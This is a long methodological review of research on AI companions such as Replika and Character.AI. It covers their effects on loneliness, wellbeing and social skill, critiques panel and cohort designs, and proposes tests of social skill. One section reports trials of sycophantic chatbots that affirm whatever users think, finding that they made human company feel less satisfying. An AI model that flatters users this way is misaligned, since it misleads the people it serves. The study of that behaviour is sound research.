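Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. One had lost a partner and chose a chatbot character who resembled her. Someone in that position would probably write sadder posts over the following year with or without a chatbot. A death in the final month barely affects matching on a whole year of earlier posts, and difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of a new event. The researchers checked earlier trends by looking at smoothed curves, which could hide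 a sudden change just before someone joined a Replika forum.

Yuan and colleagues treat a person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of their Replika use, though it may come months after they began using the app. Their search for users starts in January 2023, a month before Replika's change. De Freitas and colleagues counted 12,793 posts in Replika forums in January and February 2023, while Yuan and colleagues' sample contained 47,923 posts from the main forum over 25 months. If most of those 12,793 posts were in the main forum, about a quarter of the sample came from its first two months. Some people probably first posted because they had just lost the companion they knew, so the study would count the pain of losing Replika as an effect of starting to use it. Yuan and colleagues could test this by leaving out everyone who first posted around the time of the change.

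The definition of the starting point creates another problem, because it puts every post in a Replika forum in the "after" year. The paper doesn't describe removing these posts from the analysis. People discussing Replika naturally write about company, affection and being alone, and a program trained to recognise lonely posts might flag someone who writes that they were lonely before they had Replika. Signs of loneliness could therefore increase because people had a new subject to write about, even if they felt no lonelier.

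Posts also come from an unusual minority of users. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed posts by 3,784 people at a time when Replika had roughly 2.5 million active users, or about one poster for every 660 users. With a loneliness questionnaire, every participant answers the same questions, including people who have nothing they want to tell strangers. People who make friends and stop visiting Reddit disappear from the post data, as do people who become too depressed to post.

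Yuan and colleagues say their study can't establish true causality. Their results are a reason to investigate whether some Replika users become more distressed over a year, but they aren't good evidence that Replika makes users lonelier.

### Preparing for the next shutdown

Researchers could recruit regular users of several companion services in advance, since they can't predict which one will change next. When one service closed or changed, they could compare its users with similar users of the others. The matching would be more convincing than in the Reddit study because researchers could use questionnaire scores and recent life events, and because users would not have chosen when the change happened.

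Researchers would need at least two baseline surveys before any announcement to check whether the groups were already diverging. Each survey should cover loneliness, human contact, which companion people use, how much they use it and when they started. Ideally, records from people's phones or the companion companies would back up the answers.

Surveys two weeks and one, three, six and twelve months after the event would measure the initial loss and any later recovery. As in the deactivation experiments, people who move to a rival companion should still be counted in the affected group.

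A study like this could be fairly small if the researchers knew in advance which services each participant used. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the example's six-month effect of 0.25 SD takes about 250 people per group. If 5% of participants used the affected service, the researchers would need to have recruited about 5,000 people. In a general survey of teenagers, one in ten of whom used the companion, the average effect would be only 0.025 SD, and detecting it would take about 25,000 teenagers per group.

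The dates for the state laws are already known. Researchers must complete a baseline for New York's new rules before 1 January 2027. Researchers in California have until the end of June, unless companies change their products early.

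## Studies that follow the same people for months or years

In a cohort or panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, without asking them to change their behavior. Nobody has to start or stop using an AI companion, so the design raises fewer ethical problems than a trial, and it can run for as long as people keep answering.

If a survey in March finds that heavy chatbot users are lonely, nobody can tell which came first. With a second survey in September, researchers can check whether the heavy users have become lonelier since March, and whether the lonely people have started using chatbots more. Knowing the order of events narrows down the explanations but doesn't establish the cause, because people who were going to become lonelier anyway may already have been heavier users in March.

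### The cross-lagged panel model

The traditional way to analyse such data is the cross-lagged panel model, which has two equations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × chatbot use last time + error

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × loneliness last time + error

The numbers a and c measure how closely people's loneliness and chatbot use follow their own earlier levels. The numbers b and d are the cross-lagged effects. If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely last time, those who used chatbots more then tend to be lonelier now. If d is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally last time, those who were lonelier then tend to use them more now.

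Lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, and adjusting for earlier loneliness addresses this objection only if one score captures how lonely someone usually is. In the following invented example, one score doesn't capture a person's usual loneliness.

In a hypothetical panel, half the people are heavy chatbot users, whose loneliness averages 6 out of 10, and half are light users, whose loneliness averages 4. Perhaps shyness causes both the loneliness and the heavy use. At each survey, everyone's loneliness is one point above or below their own average, by chance. Heavy users spend either 4 or 6 hours a week with a chatbot and light users either 0 or 2, also by chance. Chatbot use and loneliness have no effect on each other. The table covers only the people who scored 5 for loneliness at the first survey.

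| Type of user | Weekly hours at first survey | Loneliness at first survey | Average loneliness at second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Heavy | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Light | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Light | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A loneliness score of 5 means a good month for a heavy user and a bad month for a light user. By the second survey, both groups have returned to their usual levels on average, so people who started out equally lonely are now 2 points apart. If researchers fitted the cross-lagged model to the whole panel, they would get b = 0.33, as though each weekly hour with a chatbot added a third of a point of loneliness. They would also get d = 0.33, as though each point of loneliness added 20 minutes of weekly use. They might well describe this as a vicious circle, although neither chatbot use nor loneliness affects the other here.

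Real data can produce the same illusion. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, where the two variables in each pair had a correlation between 0.20 and 0.70. The model produced a significant "causal" effect in 98% of the pairs. The median effect was larger than the median in the published literature.

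### Comparing people with themselves

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person. As Speyer, Ushakova and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation*, explain, it first splits every score into three parts:

score = group average at that survey + person's lasting difference + temporary deviation

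The lasting difference is the random intercept. The model then applies the cross-lagged equations only to the temporary deviations. For loneliness, the equation becomes:

loneliness deviation now = a × loneliness deviation last time + b × use deviation last time + error

A positive b now means that people are lonelier than usual for them after a period of using chatbots more than usual. In the example, heavy users' loneliness averages 6 at the second survey whether they had spent 4 or 6 hours with a chatbot, and light users' loneliness averages 4 whether they had spent 0 or 2. The model therefore correctly gives b = 0.

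*Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that comparing people with themselves accounts for everything about them that stays the same and has a constant influence, even if nobody measured it. In the example, the researchers would not need to know that shyness was involved.

The model needs at least three surveys to distinguish lasting differences between people from temporary loneliness that fades slowly. Either could make people's loneliness scores correlate at, say, 0.6 from one survey to the next. If lasting differences are the cause, the first and third surveys will also correlate at 0.6, but if fading loneliness is the cause, they will correlate at only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work that found estimates from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four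 surveys.

Methodologists still disagree about how often to use the random-intercept model. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, used simulated data to show that the older model is very likely to find effects that don't exist and can sometimes underestimate real ones. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that adjusting for measured characteristics is often a reasonable alternative. That works if researchers have measured the right characteristics. For chatbots and loneliness, nobody yet knows all of them, so the older model seems riskier.

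The random-intercept model, however, has a serious weakness in detecting delayed effects. Suppose someone uses the invented companion from the start of this report equally often throughout a study, and becomes 0.02 SD lonelier every month. Their use never deviates from its average, so the model can't link the growing loneliness to it. If the harm happened before the first survey and then levelled off, the model would treat it as a lasting difference between that person and others, and exclude it from the estimated effect. A null result is therefore good evidence against effects that soon follow a change in use, but weak evidence against slow harm from steady use.

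### How long to wait between surveys

The interval between surveys can determine a study's conclusion. If three research teams surveyed new users of the invented companion again after one, five and twelve months, the first would conclude that it helps, the second that it has no effect and the third that it does harm. Each conclusion would be correct for the interval studied.

A study with a long interval between measurements can also miss a brief effect. If a month of heavy use raised loneliness by 0.20 SD and the effect then halved every month, only about 0.01 SD would remain after four months.

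Some researchers instead link use and loneliness measured in the same survey. But Statistical Horizons' *Getting the lags right* points out that if a model allows one variable to affect another at the same moment, it is hard to tell whether the estimate reflects an effect in the opposite direction. A better solution is to survey people weekly for a month and repeat this every six months for several years. That would catch both brief and slow effects without surveying people every week for years.

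### Life changes and dropout

The random-intercept model adjusts only for things that stay the same. If a break-up leads someone to talk to a chatbot more in April and leaves them lonelier in August, the chatbot could still appear to have caused the loneliness. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* warns that confounders that change over time can produce the same kind of false findings in this model as in the older one. They can even make people appear to have lasting differences when they have none, according to simulations described in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024). Researchers can ask about break-ups, house moves and new jobs in every survey, but they can't list everything that makes people lonely.

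Long studies also lose participants. Suppose that over a year chatbots make 400 of 1,000 users 0.30 SD lonelier and have no effect on the other 600. The average effect is 0.12 SD. If half of the lonelier users and three-quarters of the others answer the final survey, the average effect among respondents is 0.09 SD. Adjusting for how people felt at the start would not correct this underestimate, because the increase in loneliness came later.

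Researchers sometimes analyse only people who answered every survey. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, by Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, used 4,518 observations of 753 Finnish adults over six surveys, exactly six per person. Complete records make it easier to study changes within people, but people who answer six surveys in a row may have steadier lives than those who don't.

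### What the social media cohorts found

Social media researchers have used within-person models for several years and have mostly found small effects. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, applied the random-intercept model to a large representative panel of adolescents. They concluded that social media use did not strongly predict life satisfaction. The effects were "small at best", ran in both directions between social media use and life satisfaction, and varied with gender and the method of analysis.

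An average over all adolescents could hide larger effects at certain ages. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) examined two British datasets with 84,011 people aged 10 to 80. They compared people with one another and found that the link between heavier use and lower life satisfaction was strongest in early adolescence, the only period when it differed between the sexes.

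They then followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. Using social media more than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls at 11 to 13, boys at 14 to 15, and both at 19. Puberty tends to start earlier in girls, which might explain the difference in the younger teens, and many people leave home at around 19. But dividing people by both age and sex creates many comparisons, some of which will look important by chance, so the exact ages are less certain than the idea that sensitivity changes with age. Participants again estimated their own social media use.

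The largest American cohort, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, has followed nearly 12,000 children since they were nine or ten. In 2025, Jason Nagata and colleagues used the random-intercept model on four of its annual surveys. Children who used social media more than usual in one year tended to have more depressive symptoms than usual the next. The effects were below 0.1 SD. Having more symptoms than usual did not predict heavier use later.

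That last finding conflicts with the British results, in which a fall in life satisfaction predicted heavier use. It also conflicts with *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being*, which used the older cross-lagged model on a representative sample of adults. In that study, people who were one point more satisfied with life used social media for 7 minutes and 37 seconds less per day a year later. An extra hour of daily use predicted a fall of only 0.002 points in life satisfaction.

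Age could account for much of this disagreement. Most of the ABCD children were too young to have social media accounts when the study began, so their parents may have limited how freely they could use social media when unhappy. The studies also measured different outcomes, depressive symptoms and life satisfaction, which are not simply opposites. Finally, the adult study didn't separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person, so lasting unhappiness could explain some of its apparent effects in both directions.

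The most useful lesson for research on chatbots is probably that effects can depend on age. Most panel studies of chatbots so far have followed adults, who may be past the ages at which a companion affects people most.

### Four surveys in one year

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn ran the most informative panel study of chatbot use so far. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year, and reported the results in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to PsyPost, 2,149 people answered at least one survey, 466 answered three and 979 answered all four.

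In each survey, people reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% of people in each survey had used chatbots socially, and the average frequency of use did not change significantly over the year.

People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and people who used them more went on to feel more isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

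Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is partly a matter of how people see themselves in general, which one would not expect a chatbot to change much. If so, a year may be too short to see an effect on connection. But the effect on isolation may also have been a false positive. The analysis was exploratory, which means the researchers had not committed in advance to a particular test, and the result depends on a single question. A significant effect on one measure but not the other also does not prove that chatbots affect the two differently, because the two estimates may be close together on either side of the significance threshold.

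Folk and Dunn accounted for some changes in people's lives, including moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. PsyPost reports that a break-up was followed by weaker social connection but not by more chatbot use. This makes break-ups an unlikely explanation for the main result, but people can also grow apart from a friend or fall out with family without any of these events.

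The finding is more believable because Fréget and colleagues' month-long randomised trial in France pointed the same way. The trial is better evidence of cause, while the panel covers a longer period and includes people who chose to use chatbots. Neither study shows that the loneliness keeps increasing. Testing that would require following people whose use stayed high for several years.

### A year with Character.AI

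*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied much heavier users. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The measures of chatbot use and wellbeing were largely the same as in the team's one-off Character.AI survey in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

The study avoids one weakness of that earlier survey, which recruited only current users and so would have missed anyone who had quit. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who used them mainly for companionship were no more likely to have done so.

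Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some may have grown closer to their chatbots, as the researchers suggest. But the number who described more than one kind of use also rose, from 153 to 180, so the first increase may be partly due to people giving fuller answers.

More intensive use at the start predicted more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later. Companionship use also predicted more intensive use later when it was defined as people choosing companionship as their main reason for using chatbots (an effect of 0.40), but not when the researchers identified it from people's own descriptions (0.03).

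Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. It had a small indirect link of −0.03 SD, because people who started as intensive users tended to remain so, and intensive users at the follow-up had lower wellbeing. A difference of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 49th. Companionship use, as identified from people's descriptions, and self-disclosure each had an indirect link of −0.02 SD. All three indirect links were only just significant, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.048.

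Zhang and colleagues then tested whether use displaces time with people. At the follow-up, each extra SD of intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and each extra SD of in-person time went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between intensity and wellbeing of about −0.02 (−0.17 × 0.14).

By the study's estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for about a quarter of the total link between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing, although the abstract says it mainly explained the links between chatbot use and wellbeing. The link that remained after the researchers accounted for in-person time was −0.06, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

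### What two surveys cannot establish

The indirect links all depend on chatbot use at the follow-up, which the researchers measured in the same survey as wellbeing. Someone who became depressed in the month before that survey might have used Character.AI more as a result. The study can't distinguish this from heavier use making them depressed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the problem by simulating how much people used chatbots between the two surveys. They mixed each person's first and second usage scores in different proportions, and the link with wellbeing stayed negative in every mix. But a mix of two scores is not a measure of what someone did in the months between them. The link also weakened as the simulated use moved closer to the first survey, which is what one would expect if low wellbeing at the follow-up was increasing use at the time, or if chatbots had only brief effects.

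The evidence of displacement has another gap, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up. Heavier users had less contact by then, but some may have had just as little before they started using the app. The question was also rather coarse. It offered six bands for average daily time over the past week, and the highest covered anything over three hours.

Two surveys also cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Someone who is always somewhat unhappy and always uses chatbots heavily would affect the result in the same way as the heavy users in the invented panel, even if neither the unhappiness nor the chatbot use caused the other.

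Dropout was also severe, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them could not be reached, because 59.5% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Of the roughly 480 people who could still have answered, 439 did, so few refused. But leaving Prolific may be related to changes in someone's life, such as finding a full-time job.

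The people who returned for the second survey had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who left, and they were more likely to be single. This makes simple comparisons between the surveys misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but some or all of that difference could be because the first average includes the people who later left, who had been happier on average.

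Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is unrelated to the outcome. The researchers could use the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific, but this helps only if people who do many online tasks are otherwise about as happy as those who do few. That is questionable, since people with little social life may have more time for online surveys.

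The study makes it look less likely that heavy use causes a large average decline in wellbeing, at least among people who stayed on Prolific. It also gives researchers a reason to measure in-person contact repeatedly. It is only weak evidence that using Character.AI for a year reduces wellbeing by taking the place of friends.

### Students, teenagers and general users

Other panel studies have found different results, partly because they measured different things. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier and had lower wellbeing, but changes over the six months did not show this pattern. Only programming with ChatGPT was linked to a decline in wellbeing over time. Because the study covered seven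 types of use, this one result could easily be due to chance.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third (an effect of −0.17), but the study found no clear effect between the first and second. Feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction from each survey to the next (0.16 both times), and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

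This pattern could arise because chatbots comfort people while making them less at ease with others, or because socially anxious students find chatbots more supportive than other students do. The random-intercept model might have helped to separate these explanations, but it did not produce a stable solution, so Hu relied on the older cross-lagged model. The loneliness result also varied from −0.09 with the fewest adjustments to −0.17 with the most.

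Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Average depression scores were almost identical at the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. The study therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The largest panel of teenagers predates modern companions. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents in spring 2022 and 3,843 of them again that autumn. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, and the analysis suggested this was partly because they led adolescents to use AI to escape their problems or for social reasons. Dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

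Huang and colleagues concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary. Their cross-lagged model tends to produce false positives, so the lack of evidence for harm is somewhat reassuring. But the measurements were only about half a year apart, and the study covered AI in general, including voice assistants such as Siri. We can learn little from a 13-year-old who asked Siri for the weather in 2022 about one who has confided in the same character every night for two years. The adolescents who dropped out also differed slightly from those who stayed, by 0.12 SD in depression and 0.10 SD in anxiety.

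### What long-running cohorts should ask

The long-running social media cohorts began before AI companions were common, and the panels designed to study chatbots have lasted a year at most. In one of the newer teenage samples, Barnes and colleagues asked whether Australian participants were using AI companions more or less, but had followed them for only about three months. Adding chatbot questions to established cohorts would be much faster than starting new ones and would give researchers years of earlier answers about loneliness and friendships.

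Those earlier answers matter because many participants will not yet have used a companion. Researchers could compare people who start using one between two surveys with similar people who don't, and check whether the groups' wellbeing was already diverging. Detecting the invented companion's effect of 0.14 SD after a year takes about 800 people per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier. A cohort of 10,000 in which 8% started using a companion in a given year would supply enough new users. Following them for several more years would show whether the effect grew, which the random-intercept model alone might miss.

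Asking only whether someone uses AI would be nearly useless for studying companionship, since half of American adults already use chatbots but few use them for company. Researchers should ask separately about practical help, personal advice and companionship. They should also ask which chatbot people use most, when they started using it and roughly how long they used it in the past week. If people have stopped, researchers should ask when and why, because quitting after making friends is very different from quitting in distress.

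Each survey should also repeat the same full loneliness scale and the same questions about time with other people. Zhang and colleagues could have tested whether in-person contact fell if they had measured it at the start. Social skill will need behavioural tests as well, since people may not notice their own skills changing. For teenagers, the surveys should begin by about age 10, before most have an AI companion and before the ages at which social media seemed to matter most.

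## Testing social skill directly

Chatbot researchers often measure loneliness because it takes only a short questionnaire. They hardly ever test social skill, and most rely on what people report about their social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* asked Replika users about their social health and relationships. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a four-week ChatGPT trial, asked whether people would choose to talk to AI or a human about personal issues. Even *VChatter* (2025), in which ten people practised simulated social situations for six days, measured their anxiety, loneliness and attitudes to socialising rather than how well they handled a conversation.

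Time spent with friends is a poor measure of social skill. Someone who often blunders can spend every evening with two forgiving old friends, while a charming person who has just moved to a new city spends every evening alone. Satisfaction with friendships is also a poor measure, because it depends on expectations. If a chatbot makes someone expect instant understanding, they may enjoy their friends less without having become worse at talking to them.

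### Rehearsal or lost practice

The rehearsal hypothesis is that chatbots improve social skill by letting people practise without embarrassment. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This is evidence that rehearsal helps people start difficult conversations, but not that it helps them handle those conversations better.

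The lost-practice hypothesis predicts instead that AI companions weaken social skill. People learn to get along with others by dealing with boredom, misunderstanding and disagreement, and a companion that always agrees gives them little practice. The Kroc Institute (2026), a peace studies centre, argues that such relationships erode people's capacity for conflict and negotiation. This could happen because the companion takes up time that people would have spent with others, or because people come to avoid the awkward parts of human conversation, even if they spend as much time with others as before.

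Each hypothesis could be right for different skills or different chatbots. A companion might make someone better at starting conversations but worse at repairing them, and a test that gave only a total score would miss both changes. CDI's *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills* describes AI coaches that withhold answers so that students experience the friction they need in order to learn. The developer of a companion app that depends on people enjoying its company has less reason to add this friction.

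Rehearsing with an AI companion could improve social skill within days, while the harm from lost practice with people would probably take months or years to show. Short trials are therefore more likely to detect the benefit than the harm.

### Five days without screens

Researchers had the same worry about screens. In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) studied 51 Californian sixth-graders who spent five days at a nature camp with no phones, televisions or computers. The comparison group was 54 sixth-graders from the same school who had ordinary lessons that week and went to the camp later.

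Both groups took two tests on Monday and again on Friday. In the first, they saw 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and decided whether each person was happy, sad, angry or fearful. In the second, they watched short scenes without the dialogue and described what the characters felt.

| | Camp, before | Camp, after | School, before | School, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on faces | 14.02 | 9.41 | 12.24 | 9.81 |
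| Score on silent scenes | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

The campers improved more on both tests, but the school sent a whole year group to the camp rather than randomly assigning children. Jarrett (2014), in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?*, points out that the campers began with worse scores and mostly just caught up. That is true of the faces, where the groups finished less than half an error apart, but on the silent scenes the campers finished three points ahead. The campers also took the first tests straight after getting off a bus, when they may have been too excited to concentrate.

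Even if the camp improved the children's skills, the cause could have been sharing cabins, building shelters together or being outdoors. Uhls and colleagues accept that they can't separate these from the absence of screens, and they did not test whether the gains lasted. The study does show that 11-year-olds can take such tests twice in a week. It provides weak evidence that screens had harmed the children's skills, and almost no evidence about what years of screen use would do.

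### Teacher ratings twelve years apart

Downey and Gibbs (2020), in *Kids These Days*, looked for a slower effect by comparing two large national samples of American children, one starting school in 1998 and the other in 2010. Teachers and parents rated the children from kindergarten to fifth grade on social skills such as making friends, comforting others and controlling their tempers. The ratings did not fall between the two cohorts, even though home internet use rose from 10% to 55%, according to BYU's *Is too much screen time for kids making it harder to talk*.

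This is much better evidence about long-term effects than the camp study, but it could miss a decline across a whole generation. Scott, King and colleagues (2023) explain that teachers have to choose a frame of reference when they rate a child, and that this frame differs between teachers. If teachers compare children with their classmates, and the whole class has become slightly worse at sharing, the ratings may stay the same.

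Downey and Gibbs also compared children within each cohort, which largely avoids that problem. Children with heavy and light exposure to screens developed similarly, except that those who went online for games or social networking many times a day had lower social skills. Those children may have gone online because they got on badly with their classmates. The younger cohort finished fifth grade in about 2016, before today's AI companions existed, so the reassuring overall result comes from children whose devices mostly couldn't hold a conversation.

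### Chatbots that always agree

The large chatbot study that comes closest to a direct test of social skill measured people's feelings about human company. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Sycophantic AI affirms whatever users think, whereas the neutral version in these studies presented several perspectives without taking sides.

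In the longest study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The researchers detected no difference in time spent with others, so measuring only time would have missed the effect on satisfaction. But satisfaction ratings don't measure whether anyone's social skill changed.

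The satisfaction result compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that using a sycophantic chatbot is worse than using none. Ibrahim and colleagues had also listed satisfaction before the study as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The result is still a useful warning, because 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three styles in another of the studies chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A trial that gives people a neutral chatbot may therefore underestimate the effects of the chatbots they would choose themselves.

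Two of their single-conversation experiments are more relevant to lost practice. In one, with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand it (by 0.18 SD), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 SD). Someone who often felt that way might start fewer difficult conversations. In the other, with 1,099 people, sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Of all this work, this experiment comes closest to testing a social skill, but one conversation is far too short to reveal a loss of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues mention an effect on social skills only as a possibility.

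### Do trained skills carry over to people?

The best evidence for rehearsal comes from a chatbot that teaches autistic people to respond to others' feelings. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to use the chatbot, Noora, for four weeks or to wait. Noora might say that it has been feeling tired and unable to concentrate. The user decides whether the statement is positive, neutral or negative, then replies and gets feedback. The researchers asked participants to complete 200 of these exercises.

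The researchers filmed each participant in a 20-minute conversation with a person before and after the four weeks to test whether the training carried over. Independent raters scored the replies. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the share of suitably empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and hardly changed in the waiting group.

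This is a gain with a human partner, but the test closely resembled the training. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) explains that the partner was a team member who worked statements calling for empathy into a video call. Replying well to such statements is easier than noticing that a friend has gone quiet. In a second study, which Dolan also describes, job coaches slipped similar statements into everyday conversation with three autistic interns at a hospital. The interns started using Noora at different times, and each improved soon after starting, which makes coincidence less likely. But three people are too few to show how often the training works, and the coaches scored the replies themselves.

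Noora's designers deliberately did not make it a friend, and it doesn't hold open-ended conversations. Its results support rehearsal with a coach that corrects mistakes, but provide little evidence about chatting with Replika, which doesn't correct them.

An aid that works during a conversation can improve how people communicate without teaching them anything. Algahtani (2026), in *Using natural language processing to support digital communication*, gave 16 autistic people a tool that advised them as they communicated. Over eight weeks, their score for clarity of communication rose from 3.12 to 3.89. Researchers would need to test them with the tool switched off to find out whether they had learned anything.

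Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test with a home robot in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*. They recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already used Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin with stories and quizzes, and randomly assigned half the families to put it away for eight weeks. The children took a test, scored out of 28, in which they judged people's feelings from photographs of the people's eyes.

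| | Start | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kept | 13.80 | 13.63 | 13.26 |
| Robot put away | 13.75 | 14.89 | 16.61 |

The gap grew from 1.3 points at four weeks to 3.4 at eight, so a one-month trial would have missed most of it. Repeating the same test may have raised scores, but both groups took it equally often. Children who kept the robot were less anxious, so a trial that measured only distress would have favoured the robot.

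These results call for caution because only 37 children finished, and the ratings of empathy and social motivation came from parents or guardians who knew which group their child was in. In 11 of the 18 families that put the robot away and finished the trial, adults also spent more time reading or playing with the child. That extra attention could explain the improvement, although the robot may have been what displaced it before.

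*Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial of 73 autistic children in which therapy with a robot improved social communication more than the same therapy without one. Structured teaching may explain why the result differed from Qrobot's, since families used Qrobot however they liked. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 studies, which found that skills carried over better when the training resembled real life. None of these trials shows how companions affect people who are not autistic.

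### Four kinds of test

Researchers already have usable tests, though each covers only part of social skill. The costs and intervals in the table are rough judgements.

| Test | What it captures | Cost | How often to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by teachers, friends or partners | Everyday behaviour over months | Low: a few minutes per form | Once or twice a year |
| Filmed conversations with strangers | Starting, sustaining and repairing a conversation | High: about an hour of staff time per person | Every 6 to 12 months, with new partners |
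| Emotion-recognition tasks | Reading faces, gestures and tone | Low: a few minutes on a screen | Once or twice a year, with new items |
| Sampled audio of daily speech | How much people talk, and how they do it | High: recorders, transcription and privacy safeguards | A few days at a time, several times a year |

Ratings suit large studies. *Reciprocal Relations Between Children's Social and Academic Skills Throughout Elementary School* (Caemmerer and Hajovsky, 2022) used teachers' ratings of 7,963 children, collected at least once a year for six school years. But children change teachers, and Scott and colleagues warn that ratings detect change poorly because they rely on teachers' memories. An adult's friend or partner could rate them for years, but a partner who resents the chatbot may give the user lower ratings, and the loneliest people may have nobody to ask.

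Filmed conversations with a stranger come closest to measuring social skill directly. The stranger could politely disagree or misunderstand something, since a pleasant chat would not test whether people can repair a conversation. Raters should not know who uses a chatbot. With one partner and two raters, a 20-minute conversation takes an hour of staff time, so testing 800 people three times would take 2,400 hours. Raters also need to agree on what counts as skilled. *Reframing communication between autistic people and neurotypical social workers through artificial intelligence* draws on the "double empathy problem", the idea that communication breaks down between autistic and other people because their worldviews differ. On that view, scoring only the autistic person would wrongly put all the blame on them.

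Emotion-recognition tasks are much cheaper, but people get better at them with practice. In the camp study, the children who stayed at school made 2.4 fewer errors on the faces task after five days. Researchers therefore need a comparison group and, ideally, different items each time. People who score well may also still respond poorly to the feelings they recognise. One guardian told Meng and colleagues that a child could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

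Audio samples measure practice more than skill. Participants carry a recorder that switches on for short, random intervals. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Valeria Pfeifer used such recordings from 22 studies, covering over 2,000 people aged 10 to 94. She estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Today's chatbots can't explain that decline because it came before them, but it shows that the method can detect slow change. Researchers studying AI companions would have to protect the privacy of other people nearby and separate speech to people from speech to chatbots.

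The methods would work best together. If people's social skills decline because they get less practice, the recordings should show them talking less, or avoiding disagreement, before their filmed conversations get worse.

### Why children and adolescents need their own studies

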